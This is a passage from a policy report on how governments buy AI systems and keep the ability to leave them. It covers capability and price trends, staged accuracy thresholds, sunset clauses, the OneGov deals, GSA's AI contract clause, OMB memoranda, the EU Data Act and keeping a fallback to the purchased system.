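A supplier whose AI system has just failed a test can argue that the underlying technology is improving extremely fast, an argument the builders of Phoenix and the Virtual Case File did not have. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, measures this improvement by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

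METR's time horizon trend doesn't seem to depend much on how METR timed the human workers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

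Prices are falling too. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year. It falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. If $500,000 of the claims software's $4 million annual fee pays for running the model, a 13-fold fall would save about $460,000. Most of the fee pays for things such as support and connections to the agency's databases, which won't become cheaper at that rate.

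General progress is a poor predictor of whether one deployed system will improve. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that they are much cleaner than most real work. On METR's headline measure, a model also counts as capable when it succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for deciding disability claims. METR doesn't report a 99% measure because that would require many more tasks.

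Results from real workplaces are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two models that lead its general index of capabilities. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

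*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete inside the company with the length that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length is 33 times the real one. The exact ratio is uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a different index into task lengths, but a much smaller gap would still matter to a buyer.

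Progress on work that needs judgement is harder to measure, though METR has seen some. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found newer models' designs for AI evaluations had gone from clearly below their standard to borderline above it in a year. Progress in reading medical evidence is probably easier to measure than progress in such design work but harder than in software tasks, since officers can check a decision, but only by redoing much of the work.

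Even rapid progress in AI helps the agency only if the supplier installs a better model and the old model was causing the errors. A new model would not have fixed the wage-averaging rule in Michigan's fraud system, for example. Before giving the supplier more time, the agency can test the newest available models on fresh claims of the kind the software got wrong. If they do well, the supplier may only need to upgrade the model. If they make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely to be missing records, a bad rule or a task that is still too hard.

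Good results on such a test are also a reason to consider leaving. In Section 1's rule, faster progress raises the value of staying, *S*, but also the value of the best alternative, *A*, because rival suppliers can use the new models too. An agency that expects AI to become good enough next year can often leave now, keep its officers working and buy again then. It would still benefit from the general progress and wouldn't pay for a failed system in the meantime, although it would have to pay for a new purchase.

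### Fixed thresholds and required improvement

The two products in Section 1 that scored 88% after six months would both fail a fixed 95% threshold, although one was improving and the other had stalled.

The contract could instead require a rate of improvement, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure it. If the improving product keeps gaining five points a quarter, it will reach 95% in about month 10. But its error rate fell from 17% to 12% in the latest quarter, and if errors keep falling by the same proportion, 29% a quarter, it won't reach 95% until about month 14.

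Later gains may also be harder than earlier ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that requires the same proportional gain every quarter could fail a product that is still making useful progress.

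Measuring improvement also takes more cases. To confirm a rise from 88% to 91.5%, the agency would need about 930 claims in each round, compared with 150 for the fixed test. A supplier could also make its improvement look larger by starting with a weak version.

A schedule of fixed thresholds avoids most of these problems. The contract might require 80% at month three, 87% at month six, 92% at month nine and 95% at month twelve, with the software running alongside staff until it reaches 95%. Both products would be on track at month six, but the stalled one would fail at month nine. The extra quarter would cost $1 million in fees at the claims software's usual price, so the agency should negotiate a lower fee for this period. The schedule should also have a final date, because a supplier can always promise that next quarter's model will be better.

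### How thresholds get relaxed

When officials lower a standard, they rarely announce it. New York's technology office changed which questions it counted, Canada's Phoenix team cancelled the pilot, and England's Department of Health negotiated over Lorenzo's defects instead of enforcing the limit.

Some changes to measures are justified, such as the Ministry of Justice's correction of an unfair baseline for probation. A contract therefore needs a way to correct a bad measure without letting the project team rescue a failing product. It could require that any change be made before the evaluator draws the next sample, explained in writing, and approved by an official outside the project. After the score is known, the contract should allow no leeway beyond the retest already written into it.

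Publishing each result with the number of cases the evaluator excluded would make an unannounced change of denominator easier to spot. The experiments in Section 3 suggest that it also helps if someone outside the project sets the threshold.

The agency and supplier can still agree to waive these requirements, as Hart and Moore's work on renegotiation implies. The arrangement is stronger if a budget office releases the next year's money only after it receives a passing result directly from the evaluator. To reduce the risk of a milestone that the software always passes, the evaluator's fee should be the same whatever the result, and the project team should not be able to replace the evaluator.

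## Expiry dates, renewals and sunset clauses in practice

Many systems stay in use because nobody decides to end them. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending a contract or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Officials who want to keep the system then have to make the case for it.

Suppose the claims software misses its accuracy threshold in the first year and nobody at the benefits agency acts on the result. Under a contract that renews automatically unless the agency gives 60 days' notice, the agency owes another $4 million, but if the later years are option periods, the contract ends.

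### Contracts, permissions and budgets

When a contract expires, the supplier no longer has to provide the system and the agency no longer has to pay for it. When a legal permission expires, such as a city council's two-year approval for police to use facial recognition, using the system becomes unlawful, but the agency may still owe the supplier its fees. When a budget line expires, the agency has no money to pay, even if the contract and the permission have years to run.

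An agency should make its permission to use a system and its contract for that system end on the same date. If the permission for the claims software ended in June and the contract in December, the agency would pay $2 million for six months in which it couldn't use the software. The end of a permission isn't always final, though, because Congress regularly funds programmes whose legal authorisation has lapsed.

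### What happened under sunset laws

Most research on sunset clauses is about laws, not purchases. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) examines US statutes that end on a set date unless Congress reauthorises them. It favours such statutes for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act early and decide again when they know more. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) is much more sceptical and argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date doesn't produce evidence, so an agency buying an AI system also has to schedule a test of it.

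Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977. State law sets a date for abolishing an agency unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). According to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led Texas to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and to abolish another 54 while transferring or merging their work. If each abolition followed a separate review, about 7% of reviews ended in closure, 9% in reorganisation and 84% in continuation.

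Those percentages probably understate how often agencies close when they face expiry, because Texas also reviews bodies that have no expiry date. Nine of the 12 entities in the 2024-25 cycle were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission.

Continuation often came with changes. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. In the 2016-17 cycle, Texas reviewed 24 entities and passed 17 sunset bills (Texas Comptroller, 2017). The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures more influence over state agencies. An agency could similarly use expiry to get better terms from a supplier, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did when it renegotiated its health record contract into one-year terms.

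A renewal is also an opportunity to expand what is being renewed. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that interest groups have used sunset bills to expand agencies. An AI supplier could do much the same by offering a renewal discount in exchange for more users or products.

Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 statistical study of the states by Jones and Quandt. They found the most consistent gains from sunsets that apply to whole agencies, though the size of the gains varied a lot between states. They concluded that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. That is plausible for AI contracts too, but a state agency has employees and voters to defend it, and a 12-year cycle is too long for software that changes every few months. Mushkani's *The urban right to AI* (2026)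 proposes sunset clauses and periodic recommissioning for cities' AI systems, but no results from cities are available to show whether this works.

### The OneGov AI deals

The largest recent example of expiring AI purchases is OneGov, which launched in April 2025. Under this programme, GSA negotiates software prices for the whole US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered federal agencies their AI products for a dollar or less in the first year. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

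| Product | First price | Expiry date before extensions | Extensions | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | None, replaced by a new deal | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 30 September 2026 | To 31 October | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 | To 15 November, then 28 February 2027 | $0.47 per agency |

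The latest terms come from *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for AI products, which also lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 per agency until March 2027. The price units were also unclear, because GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency, but GSA's *OneGov IT* later listed it at $1 per user.

The expiry dates also changed. An earlier version of GSA's list gave 13 August 2026 for ChatGPT and 31 December for Gemini. Some of the difference may come from confusing the last day to order with the last day of access. An agency planning an exit needs to know both dates, because an order placed on the last day of an offer might run for another year.

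The extensions to the Claude and Gemini deals were bridge extensions, which briefly continue an expiring arrangement while the parties work out what comes next. Anthropic's lasted one month, and GSA announced the new Claude deal four days before the extension ended. Google's second extension appeared on GSA's website on 17 November, two days after the previous one had expired. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google declined to comment and GSA did not immediately respond.

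The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals set no minimum purchase and charge by usage, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived its monthly licence fee of $15 per user and opened the deal to state, local and tribal governments, a potential 23 million people.

Usage charges can be hard to predict. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, of whom 9,500 each use $5 of tokens a month at list price and 500 each use $200. With a 50% discount, the agency pays $885,000 a year, and the 500 heavy users account for about two-thirds of it. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites similar warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester. A percentage discount doesn't cap the bill, since the list price can rise.

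The new terms set no minimum purchase, so an agency can leave cheaply at any time. But an agency that pays by usage can also continue until the end of 2028 without anyone making a decision, unless its own order ends sooner. Under the first ChatGPT deal, subscriptions did not renew automatically, so an agency that did nothing would eventually lose access. The OpenAI agreement includes a progress checkpoint after one year and requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). GSA has not published a threshold for the checkpoint or said what would happen if progress were poor.

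### Whether performance decided the renewals

No public document shows that measured performance decided any of the OneGov renewals. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official, had said GSA would consider demand, performance and market conditions when the deals expired, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026). In August 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said GSA looked at "what makes sense for the government" and at which offers had not been widely adopted. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) also quotes a NASA official who said OneGov had helped "prove value", but it gives no measurements.

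When GSA (2026) announced the new OpenAI deal, it said it was renewing agreements "where appropriate" and credited OneGov's AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings. The figure probably measures discounts from normal prices, in which case it would not show whether the tools saved employees any time.

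Individual agencies may have better evidence that they haven't published. A useful renewal file for a chatbot would show how many staff used it each week, how long a sample of tasks took with and without it, and how often the answers were wrong. The cheap first year was a good chance to collect these figures.

### Cheap trials and dependence

Critics of the OneGov prices worry that agencies will become dependent before they pay the real cost. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in an August 2026 webinar that most people stay with the tool they have because moving their work is a lot of trouble. She argues that agencies had the most leverage before the promotional prices ended, and should have used it to secure terms and build the capacity to leave. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also warns against suppliers who bid below cost and expect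 to recover the money later.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, made the related objection that an agency building its workflows around a $1 product may find leaving too slow and expensive when the price goes up. The agency also pays for integration on top of the licence.

GSA responds that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, pointed out that an agency paying full price would have had the same integration costs. The discount doesn't create those costs, but it may lead more agencies to take them on before they know whether the product is any good.

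So far, the renewals have gone better than Horton feared. OpenAI and Anthropic offered substantial discounts without minimum orders, and several rival products were available. This fits Section 2's prediction that hold-up is a smaller danger for products that many firms sell. But most agencies have used these tools for little more than a year, and their dependence could grow as they connect the tools to records and case-management software. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) reports an industry group's proposal to keep data and software portable between models.

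The low price is a good deal for an agency that treats the year as a trial, with a small group of users, a baseline and a date for deciding whether to renew. If the agency gives everyone access on the first day and measures nothing, it will mainly know at renewal that people are used to the tool.

### Making expiry a real decision

An expiry date has little effect if the agency starts thinking about renewal only a week beforehand. Suppose the claims software's contract year ends on 31 December and the agency must announce its decision by 1 November. The evaluator should finish the performance test by 1 October. That leaves enough time for the one retest the contract allows, since one person can check another 150 claims in about two weeks.

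Even this schedule leaves too little time to buy a replacement. If an award can take two years, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found, the agency has to start looking at alternatives long before the review. It also needs a fallback it can use straight away, which for the claims software means enough trained officers and a budget to pay them.

A named official outside the project should have to justify each renewal in writing, giving the latest test result, the full cost of staying and the best alternative. If the official doesn't sign, the contract ends. The experiments in Section 3 offer little solid evidence that accountability by itself makes people stop failing projects, but the rule is still useful because it prevents renewal by default.

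Bridge extensions need a limit on their total length, since each one can look harmless on its own. Google's two extensions added five months to the Gemini deal, and the Post Office has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract for Horizon while looking for a way out. An agency could allow one bridge of up to three months, at the existing price, and only when it has already chosen what comes next. Anything longer would need approval from the budget office. Under a strict limit, a supplier that knows the agency cannot extend again may hold out for a higher price, but a working fallback makes that threat much weaker.

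### When a useful service lapses by accident

Automatic expiry can end something worth keeping because officials missed a deadline or disagreed about an unrelated issue. In 2017, the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state board that licenses doctors. It had to return for a special session in July to keep the board from closing.

The example in Section 2 shows roughly how to weigh this risk. A working claims system produces $8 million a year more than its fees, so losing it for a month costs about $0.7 million. Keeping a failed system for the length of the average escalation in Section 3 loses $3.5 million. Preventing one such case would therefore offset the losses from about five accidental one-month lapses. This comparison leaves out the cost of restarting the software and the harm to people whose claims wait longer.

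For an essential service, those omitted costs can outweigh everything else. A hospital can't lose access to its patient records because an official forgot to sign a form. The expiry date could instead stop new installations and begin a planned withdrawal from existing sites. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind down, according to doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article *Sunset Advisory Commission*.

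An AI contract could include a short wind-down, perhaps 90 days at the existing price, during which current users keep access but the agency adds no new ones. This would give officials time to correct a genuine mistake. The wind-down should not be renewable, or it will become another bridge extension.

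## Contract clauses and laws that give a government the right to leave

A wind-down period or an expiry date protects an agency only if the supplier has agreed to it. Several sets of ready-made terms have come into use in the past two years, but they differ in whom they bind. The EU Data Act sets duties for suppliers regardless of their contracts. The UK Procurement Act and two White House memoranda bind public buyers. A GSA clause binds a supplier once it is in the contract, and the EU's model AI clauses are optional templates.

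These texts are mostly about data, fairness and risk. They help much less when a system breaks no rule and simply isn't good enough.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

In March 2026, GSA issued the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". In June, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

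The final version of GSA's AI acquisition policy appeared in late September and became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It is a class deviation, which serves as policy until GSA rescinds it or finishes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
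|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Duty to give factual answers | Commercial efforts | The LLM "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
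| Trigger for decommissioning costs | Termination for breaking the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Same, but only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Termination for cause |
| Cap on those costs | None | A percentage left blank for the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The narrower scope leaves out many of the systems in earlier sections. Neither FEMA's model for spotting damaged buildings nor the software in Michigan's fraud system was an LLM. The benefits agency's claims software would qualify only if it used an LLM to read the medical evidence.

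### Tests, warnings and replacement models

The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. This matters because a supplier's demonstration model may behave differently from the one connected to the claims database. The final text lists bias, truthfulness and safety among the factors to test, along with any others the government chooses, so an agency can test accuracy on its own claims. The supplier must make "best efforts" to provide the tools, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The March draft required the supplier to provide them.

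The March draft also let the government keep its test data secret from the supplier. But a right to test does not set a milestone, so the benefits agency still has to write a threshold and a consequence for missing it into its order.

All three versions give the supplier seven days to report a change that makes the system materially less accurate or less safe, starting when the supplier identifies the problem. At 10,000 claims a month, the software could process about 2,300 claims before the agency heard anything, and a supplier that never checks its model on disability claims may never identify the problem. The agency therefore still needs its own monthly checks.

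When a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is minor. In Section 8, one person needed about two weeks to check 150 claims, so 30 days is just enough for a test and one retest, and 15 days for a single test. Neither period is long enough for the larger comparison in live use, so an agency with an important system should ask for longer.

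The overlap is much less certain when the supplier doesn't control the model. If another company retires the model, the supplier only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency that bought the model through an intermediary might have had about 54 days' notice, and less time to test the replacement if the intermediary took time to set it up.

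### Who keeps the data and custom models

Both drafts required suppliers to let the government export its data in standard formats that another service can read. The March draft also banned proprietary formats that "create vendor dependencies". In June, GSA replaced this with a ban on formats, restrictions and extra costs that materially impair the government's ability to move its data. The June draft also required suppliers to provide tools for moving custom work. Section 10 covers the technical question of how well another system can use the exported material.

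The drafts gave the government ownership of custom developments, including models that a supplier had tuned for it. But the supplier must delete them at the end of the contract, along with the government's data, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Zava reports that the final text extends this requirement to "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", meaning the tuned model and the files the system uses to search and retrieve documents.

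Deletion is a sensible default for private medical records, but a bad one for an agency that is changing suppliers. If the benefits agency doesn't send the written instruction in time, it could lose two years of corrections by claims officers just when it needs them for a replacement. It may also lose the records it needs to defend a termination if the supplier appeals. It would be safer for the original order to require the supplier to hand everything over, let the agency check that it works, and only then delete its own copies.

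Even after a handover, the supplier keeps the underlying model, so the agency could own the adjustments made to it but have nothing to run them on. The corrected claims are probably more valuable, because the agency can use them to test or tune any supplier's model.

### Which failures make the supplier pay

In the March draft, a supplier was liable for decommissioning costs only if the agency terminated the contract for cause for breaching the Unbiased AI Principles, which come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". One principle required the system to be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and the other required it to be neutral and nonpartisan.

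The truthfulness principle could arguably have covered some ordinary errors, such as a chatbot stating the wrong minimum wage, but the March draft required the supplier to make only commercial efforts to meet it. Software that leaves too many claims unread, saves officers no time or is slightly less accurate than the officers would not have broken either principle. The supplier's liability therefore did not extend to poor performance in general.

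The June draft kept the same trigger but added protections for suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government first had to give specific written notice of the violation, disclose enough information for the supplier to understand it, and allow a chance to fix it. The draft set no deadline for the fix.

GSA removed most references to the principles from the final text. Will reports that a supplier's liability after a termination for cause cannot exceed 25% of the affected order, but does not list the failures that trigger this liability or say whether the notice and repair steps survived. An agency should not assume that poor accuracy is enough to justify termination for cause. It can strengthen its position by writing the accuracy threshold into the order as a requirement and stating that missing it after the agreed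 retest is a ground for termination.

The cap depends heavily on how the agency places its orders. If the claims software's $4 million annual fee is a separate order each year, the agency can recover at most $1 million, half of the $2 million cost of leaving in Section 2. If one order covers all five years, the cap is $5 million, enough to cover the full cost. But with a five-year order, the agency gives up its yearly chance to leave without terminating, which is probably worth more than a claim the supplier can dispute. For a chatbot ordered at the promotional price of $1, the cap would be 25 cents, even if the agency had spent millions on integration.

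Suspension is easier to use than termination because the final clause lets the government suspend the LLM at any time. But, as with the expired permission in Section 8, the agency may still owe a flat fee during the suspension unless its order says that fees stop too.

### What suppliers objected to

Suppliers' most convincing objection was that the clause made them responsible for models they don't control. Many government contractors build products on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written on behalf of firms that sell to the government, argued that the big model companies offer standard terms and won't renegotiate them for each contractor. A contractor may learn that a model has changed only when the developer publishes release notes, so it can't promise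 30 days' notice of a change.

GSA conceded much of this. The final clause includes the exception for models that another company retires. It also requires a supplier to pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The June draft required "due diligence" in selecting and overseeing everyone who develops or runs the model, while the final clause requires the supplier to use best efforts to vet its subcontractors.

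These changes are fair to a small contractor, but they shift the risk to the agency, which has even less influence over the model company. An agency could respond by buying directly from the model company, or by favouring contractors whose products already work with more than one company's models.

The Coalition also objected to the costs. It called the June draft's ban on "additional costs" for exporting data unreasonable when an agency wants more than the supplier's standard export tools. It also said that immediately deleting every backup was impracticable in large cloud systems, and that bidders couldn't price a liability cap that the contracting officer hadn't yet filled in. The fixed 25% cap resolves the last objection. The contract theory in Section 2 suggests that suppliers will try to recover the remaining costs through their prices.

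Agencies have good reason to make suppliers include a standard export in the price, because an agency can't easily negotiate a fair fee once it has decided to leave. Paying extra for unusual migration work is more reasonable, and the agency can ask for a price at the bidding stage.

The last group of objections concerned commercial practice. Suppliers usually sell software on their own terms, but the clause overrides any that conflict with it. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes this as a departure from about a decade in which GSA tried to match commercial terms. The final text keeps the override, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Without the override, a supplier's standard licence could forbid the tests that the clause allows.

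GSA made concessions on other commercial points. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", a demand also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By June, GSA had limited the licence to the purposes of each contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed that change but still wanted time to phase in the new duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes further objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, including to the remaining language on unbiased AI.

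The Coalition had warned that no current LLM can guarantee truthful answers, and the final text requires only reasonable efforts. That standard is realistic for a general chatbot, but a supplier of the claims software could meet it and still deliver a system that is wrong too often, which makes the agency's own threshold more important.

Some critics still fear that officials will use the clause for political ends. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define. The risk of suspension on such grounds could also lead suppliers to raise their prices, for the reasons given in Section 2.

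### What the White House requires of agencies

Two memoranda from OMB tell federal agencies how to use and buy AI. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers use. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that helps decide disability claims could well qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal.

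Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a high-impact system doesn't comply and the agency can't reduce the risk enough, the agency must safely stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is the strongest duty to stop in any of the US texts, but it depends on safeguards and risk, so the claims software could have every required safeguard, fall a point short of the contract's accuracy threshold and remain in use indefinitely.

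The memorandum also does not change what the agency owes the supplier of a system it has to switch off. M-25-22, the companion memorandum on purchases, partly addresses this by requiring contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the same practices.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to options exercised after that date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. OMB is firm about some terms and merely encourages others:

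| Subject | What M-25-22 asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Terms that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, using its own data that the supplier can't see | Must |
| Lock-in | Terms on matters such as moving data and models, transferring knowledge and showing prices clearly | Must, but the agency chooses the protections |
| New versions | The supplier meets performance standards before an update, or returns to the old version | Encouraged |
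| Reasons to stop | Criteria for ending use, such as changes in cost or performance | Should, where practicable |
| Closeout | A plan for transferring data and keeping access to it once the agency decides not to extend | Should |

An agency can therefore comply without deciding what level of performance would make it leave. The right to return to an earlier version would be particularly useful, because it lets an agency reject a bad update without leaving the supplier. But it only works while the old model still exists, and an intermediary may be unable to promise that.

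Little is known about how well agencies have complied. There seems to be no public count of the high-impact systems they have stopped under M-25-21, or of the contracts that contain M-25-22's terms. The gaps GAO found in FEMA's data rights and testing are the kind that M-25-22 is meant to prevent, but they don't measure compliance with it. The memoranda also place no direct duties on suppliers, so if an agency leaves a required term out of a contract, it can't use the memorandum to hold the supplier to that term.

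### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud service customers, including public agencies, a right to switch to another provider or to their own computers. Most AI software that a supplier runs online would probably count as a cloud service. The customer doesn't have to show that the supplier failed, which makes the Act unusually helpful to a buyer whose system is only mediocre.

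The contract can require at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has up to 30 days to help complete the move while keeping the service running, so an agency could leave in about three months. If the supplier can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months instead. The agency then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the supplier must erase it.

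Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge no more for switching than the move directly costs them, and after that date they may charge nothing. These limits apply only to the supplier's charges. If the benefits agency spends $1.5 million retraining staff and rebuilding connections to its payment system, the Act doesn't reduce that cost.

The largest gap in the Act is that it does not count early-termination penalties as switching charges. A supplier with a five-year contract might demand much of the remaining fees if the agency leaves early. A very large penalty might be unlawful, because the Act forbids contractual obstacles to switching. Even so, an agency would be wise to agree the size of any penalty before signing.

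The Act is also weaker where lock-in is likely to be worst. Its ban on switching charges doesn't cover services built mainly for one customer and not sold more widely, and suppliers of those services have fewer technical duties. Claims software built around one agency's records might not get the full protection that a widely used chatbot would. The right to take data away also excludes the supplier's trade secrets and intellectual property, so an agency that wants to take a tuned model with it needs a separate right to it in the contract.

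### Europe's model clauses and Britain's performance indicators

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are a template that public buyers can attach to a contract. The template has a full version for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The clauses include terms on documentation, human oversight, audits and rights to data sets. The buyer and supplier use an annex to specify the required levels of accuracy and how to measure them.

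That annex could hold the kind of threshold described in Section 7. But the template isn't a complete contract, and the main agreement has to cover payment, acceptance and liability. If the software misses the accuracy level in the annex, the buyer can show a breach, but the main agreement determines whether the buyer can leave and who pays. No law requires a buyer to use the template, and a supplier with a strong market position can refuse it.

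The UK Procurement Act 2023, whose main provisions took effect in February 2025, legally requires buyers to set at least three key performance indicators for most public contracts worth more than £5 million, unless the buyer considers them unsuitable for assessing the supplier. The buyer must publish the indicators, measure the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the results. New York's chatbot might have been shut down sooner under a rule like this, because the city would have had to choose its measures in advance.

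The Act doesn't require the indicators to be demanding or to measure the right thing. An AI supplier could meet three targets for uptime, response time and staff training while its software gave wrong answers. Many AI purchases would also be too small for the requirement to apply. The median state contract in Kim and Kesari's US collection is far below the British threshold.

A missed indicator isn't by itself a legal ground for ending a contract. The Act gives buyers an implied right to terminate in certain cases, such as when the supplier has become liable to exclusion from public contracts since the award. This can happen if the supplier performs badly, gets a proper opportunity to improve and still fails. A buyer may therefore be able to end a contract with a persistently poor supplier, but it must also conclude that the problem is continuing or likely to recur, and must hear the supplier's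 side before terminating.

A British buyer would do better to write a direct right to leave into the contract. It should also negotiate a right to terminate for convenience, which US federal agencies normally have but the Act does not provide.

### What each text gives a dissatisfied buyer

The table applies to a system that is lawful, has the required safeguards and meets any specific promises made about it, but does its job less well than the buyer needs.

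| Text | Whom it binds | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to negotiate or decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, final text | The supplier, once the clause is in the contract | Its own tests, warning of harmful changes, time to try a new model, power to suspend use | An accuracy threshold, a right to leave if the system misses it, an end to fees during suspension, handover of custom models |
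| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | No right against the supplier, and no duty to stop using the system | Its own standard for when performance is too poor |
| M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Contract terms on testing and lock-in | The threshold, the criteria for stopping and the consequences |
| EU Data Act | Suppliers of cloud services | A right to switch without proving fault, on two months' notice or less | A limit on early-termination penalties, and extra help if the service is custom-built |
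| EU model AI clauses | Nobody, unless both sides adopt them | A place to set accuracy levels, and audit rights | Termination, payment and liability terms |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Public buyers | Published indicators on most contracts above £5 million, and possibly a way out after repeated poor performance | Indicators that measure accuracy, and a direct right to leave |

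## Keeping a working alternative to the purchased system

The rights in Section 9 allow an agency to leave a contract, but the agency still needs a way to do the work. If the benefits agency drops its claims software and nothing else can handle the 10,000 claims it receives each month, 30,000 people will be waiting after three months. Officials who foresee that will not use their right to leave, and the supplier will know it. Canada was in much the same position when it launched Phoenix.

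### What a replacement needs

| What must survive | How the agency can check |
|---|---|
| Data, including which evidence each correction refers to | Load an export into another product |
| Settings and prompts, the written instructions a language model receives | Rebuild the system from the saved files |
| Test claims with known answers | Run them on a second model |
| Connections to payments, log-ins and other systems | Attach a dummy replacement |
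| Staff who can decide claims unaided | Have them decide real claims without the software |
| A handover plan that names who does what | Switch the software off for a day |

The exported original documents, officers' corrections and test claims will work with almost any other product, provided the export keeps the links between them. A file of 20,000 corrections is nearly useless if it doesn't identify the evidence each one concerns. The agency will usually have to rebuild AI search indexes from the original documents, because the numbers one model uses to represent a text don't work with another model. Prompts often work in another system, but not reliably.

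### Four arrangements

An agency can keep an alternative in four main ways, and can combine them. The speeds below are rough estimates for the claims software.

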